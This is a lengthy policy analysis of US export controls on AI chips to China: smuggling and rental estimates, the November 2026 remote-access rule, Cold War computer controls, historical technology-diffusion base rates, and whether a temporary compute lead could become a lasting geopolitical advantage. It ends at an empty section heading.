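Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs records. China reports receiving 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Part of this gap has a legitimate explanation, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. The paper finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade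 in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all previous years combined.

Smuggling has to keep growing to supply a significant share of the world's compute. If it had stopped at the end of 2025 and the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 660,000 H100e smuggled by then would shrink from 3 percent of the total to half a percent within two years. So far smuggling has kept up, with Epoch AI's median estimate rising from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

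### Rented chips and stockpiles

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

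Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run one for several thousand people at once. Nanos and colleagues point out that, under the rule, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

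Suppliers and lenders reacted immediately. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled. If all of this was rent at $2 per H100-hour, it would have paid for about 240,000 H100s for three years. This is only a rough guide to the size of the rental market, but it suggests that the amount of rented compute was at least a sizeable fraction of the amount smuggled.

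The rule also affects the ranking of other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can.

China may have gained more compute from stockpiling than from smuggling. Before the April 2025 licence requirement, it imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e. According to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) report, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei also got nearly three million Ascend processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC made them in breach of the controls. Each chip uses two processors and has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, so the processors could provide around 1.1 million H100e. The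 real total must be lower, because some chips fail and Huawei was short of memory.

Long notice periods make stockpiling easier, but the stockpile can't be refilled once a rule takes effect, and its chips age as quickly as any others.

### What three million H200s would do

In a report written just after President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, McGuire calculated how much computing power China would gain if Nvidia sold it three million H200s in 2026. He compared this with China's own production, using the high end of published estimates (a million Huawei chips in 2026 and two million in 2027) and multiplying the number of each type of chip by its rated performance. Chinese factories could not produce as much computing power in a year as the H200s would provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the H200s equally, each could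 build a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest one then operating.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so selling 3 million H200s in a year would add 3 million H100-equivalents of compute. That is four and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025, so even perfect enforcement in those years would have blocked less than a quarter of what one year of such sales would supply.

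Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. If American buyers took three-quarters of Nvidia's output and China got none, the American advantage in new chips would be about 20:1. If 3 million H100e went to China and American buyers took three-quarters of the rest, the advantage would fall to about 4:1. This comparison leaves out other chip designers in both countries and assumes that Nvidia couldn't make extra chips for China.

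China ended up getting very little of this. At the assumed price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October came to under 3 percent of McGuire's three million chips. He had expected the US to allow the sales but had not foreseen that China would be reluctant to buy. When Beijing blocked the H20, he called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The US then allowed sales of better chips, and Beijing restricted those too. Beijing may still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation now looks to be that it wants to protect Huawei's home market.

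Chinese AI companies would have bought many more chips. If Beijing put their needs ahead of Huawei's while American export licences were available, the gap in chips could narrow within months, so how long it lasts depends on decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

### The Cold War controls on computers

The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. They coordinated the restrictions through CoCom, a committee in Paris that started work in 1950. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods, and each government enforced them under its own laws. The lists set performance limits for computers, and companies needed an exception to sell faster machines.

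Ordinary computers kept reaching CoCom's export limits. In 1984 its members stopped restricting exports of the simplest personal computers. In 1989 the United States lifted its controls on a common type of office PC because buyers could easily get copies elsewhere. CoCom relaxed its computer limits again in 1990 and dissolved in 1994. The United States kept its own limits but raised them even faster. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002, a 27-fold increase. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer that the US government classed as a weapon.

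The H200 decision fits this pattern, since Washington cleared the chip for export after Nvidia had moved to a better generation. Gaming hardware causes a similar problem today. The October 2023 rules covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's gaming graphics card.

But the best AI chips are much easier to control than office PCs were. CoCom's limits became absurd when dozens of firms were selling millions of machines that exceeded them. Very few firms can make a leading AI chip, and Huang has pointed out that one of Nvidia's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Washington can therefore leave a limit unchanged, and it becomes stricter each year as chips improve. The A100, the benchmark for the first ban, has about a third of the computing power of an H100 and about a twelfth that of the average Nvidia chip in 2026. Even the looser policy of January 2026 covers only chips that were already on sale in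 the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security published it.

Commercial pressure is much stronger now, however. The Soviet Union was never an important customer for Western computer makers, whereas Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, and Washington took notice after it had done so only a few times. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025).

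CoCom required unanimity, so a single member could block a relaxation and the rules were slow to change. The United States can now act largely alone, since its rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It can therefore tighten the controls quickly, but a president can also loosen them without anyone else's approval.

A Soviet laboratory also needed the computer on site, whereas a Chinese developer can rent computing power in another country or use distillation to get some of the benefit of a model trained on chips it cannot buy.

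### Who wants the controls changed?

Nvidia wants US export controls on AI chips loosened. Jensen Huang has said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Besides lost revenue, the usual argument against the controls is that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them, while a ban creates customers for Huawei. This argument is weaker than it was in 2022 because Beijing now limits Nvidia's sales even when Washington permits them, so more licences might not create much dependence. Earlier denial probably contributed to Beijing's distrust of American chips, but lifting the controls wouldn't necessarily remove it.

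McGuire wants to keep the controls because he thinks compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage over China. He also disputes that Huawei is becoming a serious rival, a fear that helped motivate the H200 decision. Epoch AI's later production estimates support him on that point, at least for this decade.

The Trump administration is divided over how to regulate Nvidia's foreign sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). In an unusual press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. Export controls are normally the bureau's own responsibility, so it seems to be distancing itself from the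 rule.

Congress wants to go further. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften such provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Nvidia of putting profit ahead of national security.

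On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach this and two other chip measures to the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. One of the other measures, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to be trackable after sale. The industry opposes it, although Newsroom America relays a report that Nvidia privately told one of the Act's sponsors that tracking was technically feasible.

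Beijing officially wants the controls lifted. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the government's objections to the three measures in July. In practice, both Beijing and the American hawks want Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, because Beijing wants to build up Huawei and the hawks want to slow down Chinese AI. This hurts Nvidia and the Chinese developers, who would both like more trade.

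That surprising agreement makes a return to large-scale sales less likely in the next year or two. A law would also bind a president more tightly than an agency rule, which the White House can rewrite at any time. But if Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026, the minimum ban on Blackwell sales could expire in mid-2028, during a presidential election campaign.

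## How long did earlier technological hierarchies last?

Differences between countries in their use of older technologies have often lasted for generations, far longer than Congress would need to change American chip policy. These cases provide a base rate, or a starting estimate from similar past events, for how long an AI hierarchy might last. The most useful cases are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries adopt and improve over decades. Over the past two centuries, new technologies have reached poorer countries sooner and sooner, but those countries have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

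### How long new technologies took to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) reports that countries adopted a new technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The study covers 166 countries and 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars and the internet. Its data measure how much of each technology a country used, such as the tonnage of its merchant ships. Comin and Hobijn inferred each adoption date from the shape of the curve showing how that use grew.

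Use of a technology grows fastest just after it arrives, when each new version adds a lot, and later settles into a steadier trend. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but has already settled in another, the first country probably started later. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated the normal shape of each technology's curve from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the starting date that best fitted each other country's data. They dated the start of steam and motor ship use to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The Japanese date is unreliable because the Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet, so the standard curve fits its data badly.

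They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but kept only 836. Most of the others gave impossible results, such as a country adopting a technology more than ten years before its invention.

The average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers and postwar globalisation can't have started it. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in these lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

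The lags start at the date of invention, so they overstate how far followers trailed the leader. By this measure even the United States took 25 years to adopt steamships.

### Earlier access, unequal use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured adoption lag and intensity of use separately. The adoption lag is the age of the newest version in use in a country, which resembles the capability lag in AI. The intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has it, given the size of its economy. The table gives some of their averages, with intensity as a percentage of the level in 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western.

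| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
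| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Comin and Mestieri also fitted trends to these data. For a technology invented in 1820, the trends imply a typical lag of 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere, a gap of 42 years. For one invented in 1980, the gap is only three or four years.

The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. The trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western ones, but a technology from 1980 only about 25 percent as intensively. This trend fits the data much less closely than the one for lags, and computers and mobile phones had higher intensities than cars. Still, the newer technologies in the table all have lower intensities than the three oldest.

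The gap in benefits from a technology can therefore widen even as the gap in access narrows. A country whose ministries own ten telephones has adopted the telephone, but its economy gains little until farmers and shopkeepers have them too. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in adoption and use widened the income gap 2.9-fold, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and unequal use explained it in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged.

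Some newer technologies seem to break the pattern, but the evidence that use has begun to converge is weak. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extends the analysis to solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. It found that 4G arrived two years after its invention, on average, and that its intensity in developing countries was 135 percent of the level in advanced ones. But the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For mobile phones and internet use, intensity in developing countries was still only about 44 percent of the advanced level.

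Countries' use of a technology converges for a while after it arrives. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences in the use of a typical technology shrank by 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This convergence is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result if late adopters catch up at first but then settle below the leaders. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries ranked in much the same order from one technology to the next, so a country with few telephones probably had few tractors.

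### Countries that changed places

Japan is the best-known exception. In the 1860s it was far behind the West in shipping, but it adopted the technologies invented later in the century about as quickly as other industrial countries did. Its income took much longer to catch up. Comin and Hobijn put Japanese income per person at 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries in 1870 and 56 percent in 1920. By 1980 it was 26 percent above the average.

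Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries. Their incomes grew about 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995, an almost eightfold rise. Latin America, by contrast, adopted the older technologies faster than the average country but fell behind on the newer ones.

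*Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after World War II had also sped up their adoption of new technologies. Faster adoption probably helped them grow, although growth also gave them more money to spend on technology.

### Ding's argument about great powers

Most of the countries in these studies never competed for world leadership. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined several that did in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. As Wellisz (2024) explains in the review *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. He rejects the common view that they rise by being the first to dominate a few fast-growing new industries.

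Ding's main American case is machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. In the late nineteenth century, American manufacturers spread these tools from one industry to another and used them to make standard, interchangeable parts. Ding credits this slow process with the rise in productivity that let the United States overtake Britain. Germany led the new chemical industry at the time, and on the common view that lead should have decided the contest.

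Ding explains Britain's rise similarly. He told ChinaTalk that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its entire economy. Historians tend to focus on cotton textiles instead. His example of a failed challenger is Japan in the 1980s, which led in consumer electronics while computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, says that Japan knew how to innovate but not how to profit from its achievements.

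If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best models matters little to the balance of power. It matters more which country first gets AI into its ordinary factories, hospitals and offices. Chip controls would then hurt a rival mainly by limiting how much AI it can run.

Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. That advantage would help the American lead in outcomes last even if Chinese models were just as good. China's lead in installing industrial robots suggests the opposite, at least for manufacturing.

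However, a few industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the winners had other advantages. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources, so we can't tell how much of its rise came from machine tools. Ding's cases also concern economic power that built up over decades, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that might change a military balance within a year or two.

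### How quickly AI is spreading

ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). People could reach it through an internet connection they already had. The internet took an average of 6 years to spread and the mobile phone 14, but the comparison is a little unfair because Comin and Mestieri count the internet from 1983, years before most people had heard of it. Counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design, language models took about five years to reach the public, roughly as long as the internet.

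The best comparison of AI use across countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company takes anonymous data on the use of its own software and adjusts it for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, appear in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Earlier figures appear in Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and Digital Watch's *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries and the Global South its poorer ones.

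| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South in the share of users is widening in percentage points, as the press has reported. But the ratio has hardly changed, because the share grew by about 15 percent in the South and 17 percent in the North over the period. If the South kept gaining 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's present level in about four years.

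A country evidently doesn't need many chips for its people to start using AI, since the ranking of countries by AI use differs greatly from the ranking by compute. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in use, with at least 70 percent of working-age people using AI, followed by Singapore with 64 percent. France was close to 50 percent, and the United States ranked only 21st, with 33 percent.

In Microsoft's figures, somebody who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. The figures are therefore closer to a measure of access than of how much people use AI, and they could miss a growing gap in intensity of use like the one Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

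The data are also least reliable for the countries where the gap is probably widest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft can't directly estimate use in some countries, including many in sub-Saharan Africa, and assigns them their region's average. Data from Microsoft's software may also be a poor guide to AI use in China, where people mostly use Chinese AI services.

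### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Engineers had to build railways and power grids in the countries that used them. AI can arrive as a download or as a service from abroad, but heavy use still takes a lot of scarce hardware. AI is therefore more likely to repeat the older pattern of early access and unequal use.

Governments rarely caused the earlier lags on purpose. Britain banned the export of textile machinery until 1843, but the average country in Comin and Mestieri's data adopted mechanised spindles around 1909, so the ban can't explain most of the delay. Closer precedents for deliberate denial include the Cold War controls on computers and the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years despite great secrecy. These cases are too few and too different to give a useful average.

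The base rates describe followers that were mostly free to buy what they could afford. Chip controls should make China catch up more slowly than those followers did, but China also has far more money, engineers and factories than the typical follower in these studies. The averages could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long China would take to catch up.

AI may also help spread itself. A factory owner who bought electric motors still had to work out how to rearrange the factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and teach staff to use it. Better models can also reach new users. Digital Watch reports that AI use rose especially fast in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, partly because models had improved in Asian languages.

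The help AI agents can give with adoption is limited. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor management and weak institutions among the obstacles, and an AI agent can't fix an unreliable power grid. Firms in the leading country get the same help, perhaps from better agents.

Comparing lags in years may also be misleading because AI improves so fast. A mill owner in 1850 could make money with spindles designed twenty years earlier. A language model from two years ago is far behind current ones, so a two-year lag in AI could put a country at a greater disadvantage than a ten-year lag in spinning did.

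### What the base rates imply for each gap

The historical record supports an estimate of about one to four years for the gap in ability. The upper end is how much longer non-Western countries took than Western ones to adopt technologies invented around 1980. The lower end comes from extending the same trend to the late 2010s. Despite the chip controls, Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones by less than a year, which is shorter than this range. Current evidence should count for more than the historical base rate here because it measures the gap directly.

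The closest historical measure for chips is the gap between countries in how much they use a technology, which shrank by 4 percent a year. The American lead over China in compute is about 7:1 in total but 28:1 per person, since China has four times as many people. China would match the American total once the per-person gap fell to 4:1. If the logarithm of the per-person gap shrank by 4 percent a year, this would take about 22 years. At 6 percent, a plausible rate for newer technologies, it would take about 15.

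A range of 15 to 25 years is therefore a reasonable starting point, and it includes the 18 years ASML took to get from its first EUV prototype to chips on sale. But this is the least reliable of the three estimates. The world's stock of AI chips is growing much faster than most older technologies did, so a country that could buy them freely might catch up within a few years, but one that could neither buy nor make them might never do so.

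The gap in outcomes has lasted longest. The fastest cases, in East Asia, took about 35 years to go from poor to fairly rich, Japan took around a century, and most poor countries still haven't caught up. Income depends on much more than one technology, so the part of the gap due to AI could close sooner. China also already has a large industrial economy, so it doesn't have to repeat all of Japan's climb. For a country like Malawi, the longer end of this range is more realistic, even if its people can use a good model today.

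## Could a temporary compute lead produce a lasting political order?

The historical averages describe followers that had decades to catch up. According to the window argument, a follower in AI may not get that long. A lead of a few years could settle the political order for much longer if AI able to do most research arrives while the lead holds, and before China has enough chips of its own. The argument has five premises:

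1. AI able to do most research will arrive soon.
2. When it arrives, the United States will have far more compute than China, and China will still be years from making enough chips.
3. The shortage will keep China from building such AI, or from running enough of it to compete.
4. The American advantage will then grow, or turn into economic and military strength, faster than China can copy it.
5. The United States will be able and willing to use that strength to create an order that outlasts its lead in chips.

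The first four are empirical, but only the second and third concern things researchers can already measure fairly well. The fifth combines an empirical claim about what such strength can achieve with a guess about political choices.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known early version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought it would take millions of chips, which he was certain American companies would have. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. Amodei was unsure whether that would last, but since AI can help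 build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage".

The distinction between having and lacking millions of chips has since become less clear. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, though these were shared among many companies. Its range for smuggling through 2025 includes one million H100 equivalents, although Amodei had thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

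Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two possible worlds. In both, transformative AI has arrived by 2028, and they differ mainly in what the US government does beforehand.

In the first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, so China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI. This attracts allies and talent, which strengthen the lead, and democracies set the rules for the technology.

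In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world, which gives Beijing influence there.

The paper also assumes that China has kept up mainly through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and it asks for legal help against distillation and government support for American AI exports. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

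The 12-to-24-month lead is at least plausible, but stricter controls and the policy of denying China distillation would both have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the controls widened the compute ratio from 7:1 to 25:1, and China also lost a threefold saving from distillation. China would then need an extra 11-fold gain in efficiency to match each new American model. That takes 16 months if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, or about 10 months if it improves 20-fold. Adding the present lag of about four months gives a lead of 14 to 20 months.

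In late 2026, the gap in chips resembled Anthropic's first scenario, while the gap in models resembled its second. Washington had restricted rented chips and Huawei was far behind Nvidia, yet the best Chinese model came out only two months after the American model it matched. So far, the third premise has held for the number of AI systems China can run but not for their quality.

### Which comes first, powerful AI or Chinese chips?

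The length of the window depends on when powerful AI arrives and when China reaches chip parity. Powerful AI here means AI that can do most research, and chip parity means that China makes as much computing power each year as the American side's suppliers.

Both dates are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. For chips, the earliest imaginable date is about 2035. The table uses an early and a late date for each.

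| Powerful AI | Chinese chip parity | Window | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2035 | 7 years | The leader has an advantage but must secure it quickly |
| 2028 | 2045 | 17 years | The window argument is at its strongest |
| 2045 | 2035 | None | China has as many new chips as the leader before powerful AI arrives |
| 2045 | 2045 | None | The lead lasts almost two decades and ends just as it would matter most |

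Evidence from 2026 that AI is already speeding up AI research makes the first two rows more likely than the others. The last row is the most delicate, because a five-year delay in Chinese chipmaking would open a window of the same length.

China may not need parity, though. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030. That would easily meet Amodei's original threshold of millions of chips, and the window would last two years instead of seven. But the number of chips needed to compete will probably have risen by then.

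The two dates also affect each other. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and halved the time China still needed to build its own EUV machines, a target date of 2040 would move up to 2034. But the AI would also help TSMC and Nvidia, so China would become self-reliant sooner without necessarily reaching parity sooner.

A contrary view is that chip-industry policy fails whether powerful AI comes soon or late. If it comes very soon, new factories will open too late to matter. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took about five years to start producing chips there. If powerful AI comes slowly, the international hierarchy will erode before it arrives, because China will have built its own chip industry and companies everywhere will have learned to use AI. Chips will also tend to go wherever they earn the most, so keeping them out of a country will take more and more effort.

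This is a good objection to subsidising factories as a way to win a race that ends in 2028. It is weaker against export controls, which can change deliveries within months. As long as most of the world's chip capacity is less than two years old, even a ban imposed two years before powerful AI arrived would greatly reduce China's share. The objection also leaves out the possibility that powerful AI arrives between about 2029 and 2035, when controls and factories could both matter.

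### Can a lead of months become permanent?

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economies competing in AI. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. Copying shrinks these gaps, while feedback widens them, for instance when a richer country buys more hardware and learns more from using it. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges.

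The economies converged in about 20 percent of the simulations, whether the head start was 3 months or 24 months. But a longer head start made a large gap more likely. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in about 42 percent of simulations with a 3-month head start and about 60 percent with a 24-month one.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. In about five-eighths of the range for one setting, AI improves itself fast enough to widen the technology gap on its own. That implies roughly 2,500 such simulations, and 1,942 of them (about 78 percent) ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 percent) did. The result therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, whether self-improvement is faster than copying. If it is, even a three-month lead may be enough.

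Sytsma also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under control, and doesn't claim that a much richer country could coerce a poorer one.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a leader could become dominant without attacking anybody. If AI can do all work, output buys more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger:

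Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose an economy's size after t years is Y₀/(1 − kt), where Y₀ is its starting size and k is a constant, so that growth accelerates over time. The leader's bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows about 3 percent in the first year (k = 0.03), while everyone else has 40 percent and grows about 2 percent (k = 0.02). After 30 years the leader's bloc is ten times its starting size and the rest of the world is two and a half times its own, so the ratio between them rises from 1.5:1 to 6:1.

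A country with less than half of world output couldn't turn a temporary compute lead into a lasting political order alone, because the other countries could trade with each other and grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought calculates that its share would reach about 70 percent if AI gave it the same economic advantage that the industrial revolution gave Britain.

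The equation leaves out copying, which Forethought considers the best objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new machines in Germany. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, Washington would have to stop its companies from making such sales, at great cost to them. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could succeed only through a determined effort to block the spread of technology. Forethought thinks the most likely route is an American-led coalition that extends today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

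A military advantage could come sooner. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that countries with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will have "complete dominance" over those without it. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology was decisive. For an AI lead of one to two years to produce a similar gap in weapons, military research would have to run 10 to 30 times as fast as now. The leading country would then have to manufacture the weapons, and China has more factories than the United States.

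### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has held a technological lead that looked decisive before. It was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American leaders tried to use the monopoly. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that in September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket".

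The American nuclear threat was weaker than it sounded. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly chapter, the United States had 9 warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a simulated attack in late 1948, about half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far to destroy them. Meanwhile, American officials believed the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

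The monopoly probably still made Stalin more cautious. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran under pressure and accepted defeat over the Berlin blockade. The chapter attributes some of this restraint to the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

The United States also overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that a 1949 intelligence report, written only months before the first Soviet test, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A state that overestimates how long its lead will last may put off using it.

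These years did produce a lasting institution, NATO, which the United States and its allies founded in April 1949. The bomb probably contributed less to its founding than European fear of the Red Army and the American economy, which was still nearly three times the size of the Soviet one. But the case suggests that a temporary advantage can help a country build institutions that outlast the advantage, even if the country can't impose its will on its main rival. Anthropic's first scenario, which involves allies and shared rules, resembles NATO more than conquest.

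### What rivals could do

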